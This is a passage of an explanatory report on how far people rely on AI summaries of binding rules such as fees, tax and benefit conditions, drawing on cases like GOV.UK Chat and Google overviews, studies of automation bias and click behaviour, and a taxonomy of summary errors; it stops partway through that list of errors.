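# How far people rely on AI summaries of binding rules, and whether disclaimers help

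## What happens when a summary replaces the rule

An AI summary is a short, machine-written account of a longer text, such as a chatbot's answer or the overview that Google places above its search results. Many people now first read about tax rules, benefit conditions, contracts, workplace policies and medical protocols in this form, and some never open the original text, which still binds them. In the UK Department for Education's *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey?* (2026), staff report that their services turn up more often in AI-assisted search, while visits to their pages have levelled off or dipped.

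In *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, published in April 2026, Di Tunno and Starr (2026) of another UK ministry, the Department for Business and Trade, give the example of someone who wants to start a local charity and types "how much does it cost to set up a charity UK" into Google. The overview gave a price of £13 online or £40 by post, but since 1 February 2026 the price had been £100 online or £124 by post. GOV.UK, the British government's website, had a current page with the right figures, but the search software had drawn on an old, unmaintained GOV.UK page that mentioned charities. The £13 was not the previous price either, since *Significant hikes to Companies House fees in 2026* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, puts the online fee before the rise at £50.

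The department looked for guidance pages that had no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. It found 150 and chose to redirect them because people in its user research had skipped past warning banners.

### The rule, the guidance and the summary

The registration fee appears in several texts, but only one has legal force. A binding rule is a text with legal or official force over the reader, such as a statute, regulation, contract, company policy or mandatory protocol. Here it is a line in a schedule to *The Registrar of Companies (Fees) (Companies, Overseas Companies and Limited Liability Partnerships) Regulations* (2012), which ministers amended with effect from 1 February 2026. It sets a fee of £100 for a company that registers through the registrar's website and £124 for one that registers on paper. Companies House, the agency that keeps the company register,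 repeats both figures on its fees page, which is official guidance, meaning an authority's own explanation of a rule. The Google overview is one step further removed from the rule. Its source text, meaning the rule or official page from which a summary derives, was a page the department had forgotten.

Official guidance is usually right, and in this case it matched the regulations to the pound, but it lacks the force of the rule. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which writes free tax guidance for the public, warns in *Finding tax information on GOV.UK* that neither the website nor the tax authority's published manuals are necessarily a definitive statement of the law. Guidance sometimes oversimplifies, and officials sometimes change it without notice. In GOV.UK's *Terms and conditions*, the government does not guarantee that the site's content is current, accurate or complete, and accepts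 no liability for losses that come through other products that reuse it. A general notice like this, that a text may be wrong or is not advice, is a disclaimer, and AI summaries commonly carry one too.

Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a taxpayer can sometimes hold the tax authority to a clear public statement. Someone who relied on a search overview has no such statement to point to, so they bear the consequences of the error. The charity founder's mistake cost £87, but tax errors cost more. HMRC, the UK tax authority, warns in *Spotting bad tax advice online* that people are responsible for wrong information in a return even if they got the idea from someone they trusted, and that they may owe interest and penalties on top of the tax. It gives the example of chatbots wrongly suggesting that value added tax (VAT) deadlines move when they fall on a weekend or bank holiday. The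 law fixes those deadlines, so a trader who believed the chatbot would miss one. In Which?'s *4 ways AI can help with your tax return*, HMRC likewise says that customers who use AI tools remain responsible for their returns.

The US Supreme Court case *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) is much like the charity fee, but with a human official in place of the machine. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder on a disability pension, asked how much he could earn as a school bus driver without losing the pension. Until 1982, pensioners lost it only after earning at least 80% of their old job's pay for two years running. Congress then shortened the test to one year. A Navy personnel specialist described the repealed test to Richmond and gave him a 1981 government form that had been correct at the time. Richmond took extra shifts, earned $19,936 in 1986, crossed the limit and lost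 six months of payments, worth $3,993.

The Supreme Court ruled against Richmond. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the US Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out only what a statute authorises, and that an official's mistake cannot authorise more. The justices also feared that a ruling for Richmond might lead the government to cut back the free information it gives the public. The decision covers only claims on US public money. Still, if an official's advice and an official form together could not make the government bear the loss, a paragraph from a search engine is a weak basis for a claim.

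### How a language model writes a summary

A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that writes by calculating, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. LITRG's *Using apps, AI and online tax tools safely* gives taxpayers a similar explanation. The model does not look anything up as it does this. If a person asks an unaided model for the company registration fee, it answers from patterns in its training text, where an old fee may appear thousands of times and a new one rarely, or not at all if the fee changed after training ended. The answer reads just as smoothly whether the fee is current or out of date.

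With retrieval, software first searches a chosen set of documents, or the open web, for passages that match the question. The model then writes its answer with those passages as part of its input. Search overviews work this way, and so does GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, which draws only on GOV.UK guidance, according to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

With retrieval, a model can use this morning's fee, but it can also use one from years ago, because the search step mainly looks for passages that fit the question. A neglected page about charities may fit a question about charities better than a current page about companies. Di Tunno and Starr explain the £13 figure this way. Neglected pages did little harm while nobody found them. GOV.UK had 700,000 published pages by February 2024. The Department for Business and Trade's *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness*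 (2025) had already warned that bots cannot necessarily tell whether a page is correct and current. Di Tunno has also seen AI tools take figures from press releases after the department had updated the main guidance.

Errors also enter when the model shortens what the search found. The most awkward are omissions, where the summary leaves out a condition, exception or limit that is in the source text. This can easily happen with the charity question, because the fee depends on the charity's structure. The GOV.UK guide *Set up a charity* lists four common structures. A charitable company registers with Companies House and pays its fee, while a charitable incorporated organisation registers with the Charity Commission instead and doesn't need to deal with Companies House. The overview, as Di Tunno and Starr describe it, gave the company fee as the cost of setting up a charity. Their correction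 updates the company fee but also leaves out the other structures.

Staff at the Department for Education find that AI answers are more often "incomplete in ways that matter" than wrong. Di Tunno gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which said that the owner of a holiday home must have an energy rating of E or higher to let it out. After the department published a page gathering the relevant regulations, Copilot answered that it depends on several factors. This is a single before-and-after check without figures, but like the charity case, it suggests that part of what summaries get wrong comes from problems with the official pages.

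### Automation bias and how experiments measure it

A reader can catch any of these errors by opening the source text, but the time and skill this takes depend on the rule. Checking a registration fee takes one click. Checking a tax relief with exceptions in three places may take an afternoon, or be more than the reader can do.

People also check less than they could. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and either discount contrary evidence or not look for it. Psychologists described it in aviation and medicine long before chatbots. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

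The bias has two forms. People follow wrong advice, as when the charity founder budgets £13. They also miss what the machine did not flag, as when the founder sees a company fee but no mention of other structures, and never asks whether a company is necessary. Because the summary omits the condition, the founder sees nothing to doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two forms and adds that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

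*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that compared people writing prescriptions with and without automatic safety alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerting raised them by 86.6%. Participants acted on false alarms, and when the software raised no alarm over a dangerous prescription, they missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no alerts at all. These percentages don't apply to summaries of rules, which differ from drug alerts. But studies of summaries also need a comparison group without the tool, to separate the errors it causes from those people would have made anyway.

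The simplest standard measure of reliance is how often people accept wrong outputs, which researchers either plant or find. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, summarises a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. Other researchers report a recovery rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that people notice and do not follow. The recovery rate in the heart-tracing study would be three quarters if every clinician who did not accept the computer's reading had spotted the mistake.

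A third approach is to record whether people open the source text. It needs no planted error, so researchers can use it on live services. But it is a limited measure, because a reader may open a regulation and misread it, or skip it when they already know the answer. It therefore helps to distinguish deference from overreliance. Deference is acting on a summary without checking the source text, or even when the source text contradicts it. Overreliance is deference to a summary that is wrong. Deference to a correct summary saves time and does no harm.

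### When a summary leaves readers better off

People misread rules without AI too, as Richmond's adviser did. An error rate for summaries therefore means little until it is compared with the error rate of the same readers with no summary. Three quantities are enough for a rough comparison.

Let *e* be the share of summaries that are wrong on the point that decides the reader's case. Let *d* be the share of readers who act on a wrong summary when they get one. Let *u* be the share of readers who would act wrongly with no summary. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that everyone else acts rightly. Then the share of readers whom summaries mislead is *e* × *d*, and a summary helps when

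*e* × *d* < *u*.

In an invented example with 1,000 readers, if *e* is 10%, 100 readers get a wrong summary, and if *d* is 80%, 80 of them act on it. If the rule is hard and *u* is 30%, 300 readers would make a mistake without summaries, so the summaries reduce the total by 220. If the rule is easy, or the official page is very clear, and *u* is 5%, only 50 would make a mistake without summaries, so the same summaries add 30. The total is the same with or without summaries when *u* is 8%. For the easy rule, the totals would also be equal if the summaries' error rate fell to 6.25%, or if only half the readers who got a wrong summary acted on it.

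Two people can agree on how often AI summaries are wrong and still disagree about the summaries, because each has a different *u* in mind. One is thinking of a person who would never have found the regulation, let alone understood it, while the other is thinking of someone who would have clicked on a good official page and read the fee.

*e* also depends on the reader's circumstances. An overview that gave only today's £100 would be right for the founder of a charitable company but wrong for the founder of a charitable incorporated organisation. In general, a summary that omits an exception is correct for the ordinary case but wrong for the people the exception covers. The average error rate over typical questions can therefore be low while *e* for those people is close to 100%.

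The simplifying assumption makes summaries look slightly better than they are, because some readers will misapply a correct one. If 5% of the 900 readers with a correct summary did so, that would add 45 mistakes and bring the total to 125, still far below 300 but further above 50. The comparison also counts all mistakes equally, whether the reader faces an unexpected £87 cost or loses a pension.

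Warnings mainly affect *d*. A disclaimer covers the whole output, whereas an uncertainty mark signals that a particular passage may be wrong. Ideally, either would lead readers to reject only the wrong summaries, but a disclaimer doesn't identify which those are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disclaimer makes half of the 1,000 readers ignore the summary and work out the rule themselves. For the hard rule, 150 of those 500 get it wrong, and 40 of the other 500 follow a wrong summary, so the total number of readers who get the rule wrong rises from 80 to 190. For the easy rule, the total falls from 80 to 65.

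## Three views of AI summaries of rules

All sides of the debate over AI summaries of rules accept that the summaries can contain errors. They disagree about what to compare the summaries with and what a reader can do about a mistake. Some people hold that a flawed summary is better than a rule nobody reads. Others hold that the summary, with its errors, replaces the rule. A third group accepts summaries if they come with warnings, source links and human checks. The groups overlap. For example, the British officials who built GOV.UK Chat argue that the public needs short answers and that those answers need warnings.

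### A flawed summary beats an unread rule

Hardly anyone reads a consumer contract or privacy policy before clicking "I accept", which law professors Yonathan Arbel and Samuel Becher call the no-reading problem. Scholars have not agreed on a regulatory solution. In *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), Arbel and Becher propose that machines do the reading. Their "smart reader" is a language model that shortens a contract, explains a term on request, adjusts the explanation for a teenager or an expert, and scores the contract against those of competitors. They admit that mistakes are "inevitable".

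One of their own examples contains a mistake. A tablet computer's licence puts the agreement under Californian law, but gives a consumer based in the United Kingdom the law of their home jurisdiction. In the model's summary, Californian law applies, except that anyone who lives in the UK gets the law of their country. A shopper who would have skipped the clause learns something true and useful from this. But the model dropped the word "consumer", so a London firm buying tablets for its staff would wrongly think the exception covered it. Models were much weaker in 2022, but an omission like this would also matter in a newer model's summary.

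In *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher (2023) tested language models on real contracts and found that the models produced much shorter, plainer texts with occasional misleading passages. They concluded that the tools cannot replace a lawyer but could serve people well in everyday purchases, where nobody would think of hiring one. They would therefore probably accept the risk of a misleading summary for a shopper.

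Much consumer law protects people because they cannot be expected to read the small print. In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, Arbel and Becher also warn that judges and policymakers might "relax their guard prematurely" once machines can read it for consumers. A buyer could then lose legal protection because a summary was available, even if the summary was poor.

The argument for summarizing government rules is slightly different, because people do look for those rules and get lost. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the Government Digital Service's announcement of the launch of GOV.UK Chat, compares using the assistant with searching 80,000 pages of guidance. The service's earlier post, *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), gives the example of a new parent who asks what help they can get. That help is spread across the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department,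 and the assistant is meant to combine the information in one answer.

The government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), describes retirees who miss out on benefits because they have not heard of them or find the process daunting. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, says in it that navigating government "has felt like a full-time job". Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and the release cites research suggesting that the assistant could answer up to half of callers' questions.

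Some of the best evidence for this view comes from critics of such tools. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) study the chatbots and question-and-answer tools that US federal agencies use to explain the law. They report that staff at the US tax authority, the IRS, answered only 11% of the calls they received in 2021. For the other callers, the realistic alternative to an automated answer was a publication that can run to hundreds of pages.

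The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users in the British pilots said the assistant saved them time and sometimes a phone call. This is good evidence that the assistant is convenient, but it does not establish that people apply the rule correctly more often, which the argument depends on.

### The summary takes the rule's place

US law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky also worry about readers who cannot follow a regulation and have no lawyer. These readers cannot check a summary against the rule, so they may not learn what it leaves out until an official enforces it. Blank and Osofsky therefore describe government explanations of the law as "practically binding" on most of the public.

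The central idea in Blank and Osofsky's work is simplexity, which *Simplexity* (2025), a chapter of their book on automated guidance, defines as giving clear and simple explanations of the law without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to reduce it. A legislature can simplify a tax relief by abolishing an exception, but if an agency only stops mentioning the exception, the exception still applies and the law is no simpler.

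Blank and Osofsky found simplexity throughout the federal tools they studied. Some presented unsettled law as settled, some added the agency's own interpretation, and some left out exceptions and requirements. For example, Emma, the US immigration service's virtual assistant, told every permanent resident who asked about travel that they were free to travel and that a trip of less than a year "usually" does not affect their status. Emma did not ask about their circumstances. They warn that such answers could lead some people to leave the country without realising that they were putting their residency at risk.

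Officials defended the short answers by telling Blank and Osofsky that "people don't read". Arbel and Becher start from the same premise, but Blank and Osofsky draw the opposite lesson from it. People who won't read the rule won't find the exception either, so the agency's decision to leave it out is final.

They also argue that the consequences depend on the direction of the error. If a tool wrongly suggests that a taxpayer cannot claim a deduction, the taxpayer pays too much and no auditor gets in touch to correct it. If the tool wrongly suggests that the deduction is available, the taxpayer claims it and may face an audit, where the tool's answer gives little protection. A wealthier taxpayer avoids both problems by paying an adviser to read the law, and may also get a written opinion that helps protect against penalties. So the losses fall mostly on those who treat the automated answer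 as their "first and last stop". Agencies evaluate the tools with satisfaction surveys, which will not detect these losses because people who never learn of a lost deduction have no reason to complain.

It is less clear how far this applies to AI summaries. Most of the tools in the study predate chatbots that compose their own answers, and Blank and Osofsky interviewed officials, not users. Some officials insisted that nobody was really relying on the tools. Blank and Osofsky pointed to the volume of traffic in response. Emma alone had answered more than 35 million enquiries, but traffic is only indirect evidence of reliance. One official said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because staff had vetted every answer in advance. Nobody can do that for answers that a language model composes on the spot. On the other hand, the newer tools can do things that Emma did not.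 GOV.UK Chat asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous, according to the Government Digital Service.

Osofsky has since repeated this argument. In a talk reported by Graedon (2026) in the magazine of the University of North Carolina's law school, she said that the systems give answers that may be "right for most people" but wrong in a particular circumstance.

The British tax charity LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their winter heating payment. The reply began with a confident no. But repayment depends on whether total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so a pensioner who also has a little rental income or part-time pay could owe the money. Further down, the reply did suggest checking total income, but LITRG worries about the person who "simply reads the first line".

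GOV.UK Chat also works from text that is already simplified. Tax Adviser, a magazine for tax professionals, notes that the chatbot draws on general GOV.UK guidance and not on HMRC's more detailed manuals. The law is therefore shortened twice before it reaches the reader, and even a perfect summary of the guidance would lack whatever the guidance left out.

The Department for Education's design team worries more about the questions people never ask. A teenager leaving school may not know the word "apprenticeship", and a young person who grew up in care may not know that certain entitlements exist. A well-designed service tells them about these, whereas AI tools, the team writes, "only answer what they're asked". Ministers describe much the same problem when they talk about retirees who don't claim. An assistant may well mention a benefit these retirees don't know about if they ask broadly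 about help in retirement, but it probably won't if they ask only about the pension age. Mark Edwards, replying to a reader's comment on the team's post, agreed that the fall in visits points to a real demand for quick answers.

The Open Data Institute, a British research body, compared language models' answers to questions about public services with GOV.UK. It found that the models were generally accurate but that some answers were badly wrong. One small model gave a charity the standard self-assessment tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines which return is due and when. Another misdescribed Guardian's Allowance in a way that would put off people raising a child whose parents have died. The institute is not against the technology, but Elena Simperl, its director of research, wants to know "where the technology can be trusted and where it cannot" before public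 services build on it.

### Summaries are acceptable with safeguards

Many publishers of AI summaries take a middle course, publishing each summary with a disclaimer, links to the source text and some form of human review. The Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains the designers' reasons for this approach. It reports that some test users thought answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK. Others thought that only a badly worded question would produce a wrong answer, or that they would spot any inaccuracy themselves.

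Neither a short notice on the start page nor a separate page before the start corrected these beliefs well enough. The team then moved the warning into the chat as a series of timed messages, after which the user had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages described errors as a limitation of all generative AI, so that users would not think the problem was specific to this tool. Just under 80% of participants then understood that the assistant can give inaccurate information, a much higher share than before, although the team had worded the earlier question slightly differently. Users need to understand this before they will check an answer, but some who understand it may still not check.

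By August 2026, the designers of GOV.UK Chat had cut its introduction to three screens. One tells people that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check. The designers want to be open about a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy" (Government Digital Service, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026), and every answer links to the guidance it is based on.

The links were originally there to show the development team which pages the software had picked. Test users also followed them for more detail or reassurance, and the designers concluded that the pages were a sign of credibility. That could work against the purpose of the links, because readers may accept an answer without clicking if the link makes it look trustworthy.

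Human review is the weakest of these safeguards in a public chatbot, because no official sees the answer before the user does. The human review section of *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from DSIT, the department responsible for the assistant, explains that users can see the pages behind an answer and that the service encourages them to verify it. This leaves the review to people who asked because they could not easily find or understand the rule, and who need time and skill to check a summary against its source text.

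Critics reply that such safeguards protect the publisher more than the reader. A general notice leaves readers to guess which answers are wrong, but lets the publisher say later that they had fair warning. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* describe the assistant as generating answers "that may be relevant to you", which promises little. Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council commented on the designers' 2024 post that most of the effort seemed to be going into explaining why the product was not up to scratch.

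The reply is stronger about effects than about motives. A team that only wanted legal cover could have kept its first notice, but this one rewrote the warning until most users understood it. Still, the team's good intentions don't help a user who has to pay a penalty. LITRG advises users to follow the links, read past the first sentence and take screenshots of the answers.

Blank and Osofsky recommend several safeguards, including dates on every answer, a record that users can download and a route to a human official. They also want a different kind of disclaimer, one that tells people they may not be able to hold the agency to the answer or use it as a defence against penalties. They would make agencies stand by general statements made to everyone, and let people who had reasonably relied on a tool cite it against a penalty, which would shift part of the cost of wrong answers away from users.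 The research was commissioned by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Conference adopted 20 recommendations from it but, according to Graedon, did not adopt the proposal to bind agencies.

### Where the views part

The three positions rest on beliefs about how people behave, and their holders have tested few of them. Six questions divide them.

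- What do people do without a summary? Arbel and Becher picture someone who reads nothing. The Department for Education's designers picture someone who would have reached a service that guided them through their options.
- How often are summaries wrong, and for whom? A low average counts for less if the errors fall mainly on people with unusual circumstances and no adviser.
- How far do people follow a wrong summary? Blank and Osofsky infer heavy reliance from heavy use. If most readers notice errors or check before they act, much of their case falls away.
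- Does training help? Human review is worth more if a doctor or lawyer catches errors that a member of the public would miss.
- Do disclaimers or other designs change what people do? Showing that users remember a warning is easier than showing that they open the source text.
- Who should bear the loss? This is partly a question of fairness, but it also turns on how publishers would respond. Blank and Osofsky expect agencies to write more carefully if their answers bind them. The US Supreme Court feared in Richmond's case that the government would give the public less information.

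## Whether people read the rules, with or without a summary

Arbel and Becher's case for summaries assumes a consumer who never opens the contract, and the evidence on consumer contracts supports this. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies to see how many opened the end-user licence agreement, which sets out what a buyer may do with the program. One or two in every 1,000 shoppers did, and most read only a small part of it.

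In a working paper on an earlier sample of 66 companies, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) counted shoppers as having opened the licence if the page stayed open for even one second, and still found that only 0.1% to 0.2% did. They were testing the theory that a minority of careful readers keeps contracts fair for everyone because sellers don't want to lose them. In a numerical example from the theory's proponents, about a third of buyers had to be well informed for this to work.

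Shoppers opened licences a little more often when the seller was small or the product looked suspicious, but making licences easier to reach didn't stop shoppers ignoring them. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding the terms, which a summary reduces.

Companies and researchers have also hidden clauses in contracts to see who notices. The software company PC Pitstop put a clause in its licence offering a reward to users who got in touch. According to *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), a Stanford Law Review article, four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

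Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% chose a quick sign-up that let them accept the privacy policy without opening it. The policy takes about half an hour to read at a normal speed, but those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the clauses that let NameDrop share their data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and take their first-born child as payment.

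The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, as Jeff Sovern points out on a consumer law blog, and a fictitious website gave them little reason to be careful. But a repeat of the experiment with 500 adults aged 50 and over had similar results. According to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*, 77.6% of them accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and 83% agreed to terms that obliged them to give up a kidney or an eyeball.

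These figures are not estimates of *u*, the share of people who would act wrongly without a summary. Hardly anyone who skips a software licence gets into trouble over it. Contract terms also interrupt people trying to do something else, whereas someone who wants to know how much they can earn without losing a pension is looking for the rule. Without an AI summary, that person might search for an official page or phone a helpline.

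### How often helplines are wrong

Canada has unusually good evidence on helplines. Between February and May 2025, staff of the national audit office phoned the tax agency with general questions and marked the answers. They also assessed a sample of recordings of real calls. The table shows the results for questions that did not concern a caller's own account, from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025).

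| Subject | Auditors' calls: accurate | Auditors' calls: complete | Real calls: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% |
| Business tax | 54% | 31% | 80% |

The auditors used only a few questions, which may have been harder than usual. But some of the real callers only wanted contact details for another part of the agency, which are easier to give than an explanation of a rule. The accuracy of the answers people get about rules is probably between the two estimates.

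The agency itself had reported accuracy rates of over 87% since 2019. Its figure covers all kinds of call, and about 80% of calls concern the caller's own account. Staff handled those much better, with 93% accuracy on individual tax, so the high average is weak evidence of how well they explain the law.

If callers act on what they hear, their *u* is the helpline's error rate, which would be 11% to 44% for benefits and 50% to 83% for individual tax. Even if every reader followed it, an AI summary that was wrong 10% of the time would do far better than the helpline on individual tax, but it might be only slightly better on benefits.

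The auditors also put six tax questions to AI tools. Publicly available tools answered five correctly, and the agency's own chatbot, Charlie, answered two. One different answer would change a score by 17 percentage points. The agency moved Charlie to generative AI in November 2025. According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), the agency claimed about 90% accuracy in tests before the release. The agency acknowledged that it could not confirm the accuracy in real use without reviewing every conversation.

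US tax helplines look better, though the calls are less relevant because they were mostly about balances, refunds and identity theft, not general questions about the law. *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), an audit by TIGTA, the US Treasury's tax watchdog, found inaccurate information in 14 of 200 recorded calls (7%). In some of the 14, staff had not asked enough questions to understand the caller's problem, much like the chatbots that answer before asking about the user's circumstances.

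Many calls never reach staff. The Canadian agency received 32.2 million calls in the 2024–25 fiscal year, and its staff answered 10.4 million of them, after an average wait of 31 minutes. US tax staff answered more than 28 million of 68 million attempted calls in fiscal year 2025, a much higher share than the 11% that Blank and Osofsky give for 2021, but still less than half.

Neither audit covers people who find the right official page and follow it. The Department for Education's designers have this case in mind, and *u* could be much lower there.

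### What people do when a summary appears

In March 2025, 900 US adults let the Pew Research Center record their web browsing. Pew reran their 68,879 different Google searches in April, and 18% produced an AI summary. According to Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, people clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of pages with a summary and 15% of pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary on 1% of the pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

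The comparison is not randomised. In Pew's data, Google produced a summary for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types the name of a website usually wants to go there, while someone who asks a question may need only a one-sentence answer.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) controlled for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits. The difference in clicks between searches with and without an AI summary remained, but it shrank as searches got longer, so it may be smaller for questions about rules, which often take more than a few words to ask. The researchers do not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

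Pew probably also missed some clicks. It counted a click only if the next page matched a result it collected weeks later, and it recorded at most three links from each summary.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, have since tested the causal claim in a randomised experiment with 1,065 US users who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension silently removed Google's AI overviews and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as usual. A third group, which used Google's conversational search, lost so many participants that Agarwal and Sen treat its results as exploratory.

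On searches that triggered an overview, users who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for users who did not see it. Users made no such click on 72% of searches with the overview and 54% without it. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is consistent with the overview causing the difference. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page.

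Overviews do keep people from opening sources, but most searches without a click would have ended that way anyway. Of every 72 such searches in the control group, about 54 would have ended without a click even if there had been no overview. Less controlled data also suggest that searches without a click are common overall. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available website.

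When people do click, they rarely use the links in the overview. In a later article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported that these links received about 8% of all clicks. This matters for publishers who rely on source links as a safeguard.

Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen report clicks separately for searches about laws, taxes or benefits. The closest evidence is Pew's count of links, in which US government sites made up 6% of those in AI summaries and 2% of those in ordinary results. People who see a summary may therefore be more likely to see a link to an official page, even if few open it.

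A low click rate does not mean people are making mistakes, because the summary may have been right or the question trivial. Some users may also go directly to an official site, and a click may lead to a blog instead of the rule.

In the experiment, 28% of searches with an overview led to an outside website, so users checked the overview against a source they opened from the results page in at most 28% of those searches. Users' own ratings are little help in judging whether that is enough. People who saw overviews and people who didn't rated their searches about equally well, but these ratings, like the satisfaction surveys that US agencies use, miss errors that nobody notices. Measuring what users do with wrong answers requires experiments with planted errors.

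### Whether people understand plain versions better

Opening the source text helps only if the reader can understand it. In 2017, Dyson and Schellenberg assessed 407 paragraphs from government legal services websites. They found that even legal aid sites were generally too hard for most Americans, according to *Bringing legal knowledge to the public by constructing a legal question bank* (2025).

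Google researchers tested whether AI simplification helps people understand texts. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), they randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read short texts in the original, in an AI-simplified version or in both. The texts came from six fields, including housing documents and contracts, and participants did not read texts from fields in which they had a background. They then answered two five-option multiple-choice questions about each text.

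With the text in front of them, people who read the originals got 44.3% of answers right, and people who read the simplified versions got 48.2%. The gain was 3.5 percentage points for legal texts and 14.6 for medical research articles. Guidroz and colleagues think that paid survey participants, who have an incentive to finish quickly, probably scored lower in every group than motivated readers would. They designed their model to keep all the information in the original, so the result may not apply to summaries, which leave things out on purpose.

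Readers also became more confident, and they found the simplified texts easier even in fields where their scores had improved little. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor guide to comprehension. The added confidence could be a drawback with rules, because someone who feels sure they understand a benefit condition has less reason to check it.

A general summary cannot cover unusual circumstances, so readers might need summaries adapted to them. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tried personalised summaries of health research with 50 people without medical training. Each person first read three plain-language summaries by experts. For three other studies, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary for them. Comprehension scores averaged 9.83 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones. Twenty-seven people scored higher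 with the personalised summaries and 13 scored lower.

The comparison is with a good human summary rather than the original text, which is a demanding test. But participants always read the expert summaries first, so practice may explain part of the gain, and talking to the chatbot may have helped as much as the summary did. Chan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which readers understood human-written summaries better than AI ones, although they rated the two about equally. In their own experiment, people's ratings of a summary also had no clear relationship with how well they understood it.

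Personalisation also made summaries less accurate. Chan and colleagues had five language models write summaries with and without information about the reader. One of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, also ran the chatbot and graded all the summaries for accuracy. They checked its grading against that of medical annotators. Personalisation raised the share of requested help that GPT-5.2's own summaries covered from 33% to between 49% and 55%. But it also raised the share of simplified claims that the source did not support from about 2% to between 5% and 8%. Among explanations that the model added from outside the source, the share supported by medical literature fell from 64% to around 50%.

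If the same is true of rules, a pensioner who tells an assistant about their rental income would be more likely to hear about the exception that applies to them, but also to hear something not in the rule.

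## How AI summaries misstate rules

Researchers have often measured the accuracy of AI answers, but few of their figures estimate *e*, the share of summaries that are wrong where it matters to the reader. A summary can contain errors that don't matter to its reader, or be accurate in every sentence but leave out the one condition that does.

### Seven kinds of error

Omissions like the one in the charity overview are the hardest errors to notice. Arbel and Becher asked GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, to simplify the cancellation clause in Netflix's terms. The original clause made payments non-refundable only to the extent applicable law allowed. GPT-4 dropped that limit and wrote that Netflix could not give refunds, so a subscriber entitled to a refund under local law would probably never ask for it.

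An overbroad statement presents a limited right or duty as a general one. It often results from an omission, but it at least gives the reader a claim to check. In tests by the consumer group Which?, Microsoft's Copilot produced the false statement that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed.

Some summaries give an outdated rule. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes a chatbot that put the threshold for declaring a donation to a political party at £7,500, though it had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. A party treasurer who believed the old figure would only have declared more than necessary. If the threshold had fallen instead, the same mistake would have led them to break the law.

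Some AI summaries give a rule from the wrong jurisdiction. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes chatbots that presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Summaries also replace defined terms, which are words that a contract or statute gives a special meaning. Ken Adams, who writes about contract drafting, gives an example in LegalSifter's *Something Else to Not Use AI For* (2024). The original sentence distinguished "Services", "Deliverables" and "Indemnified Items", and ChatGPT called all of them "work".

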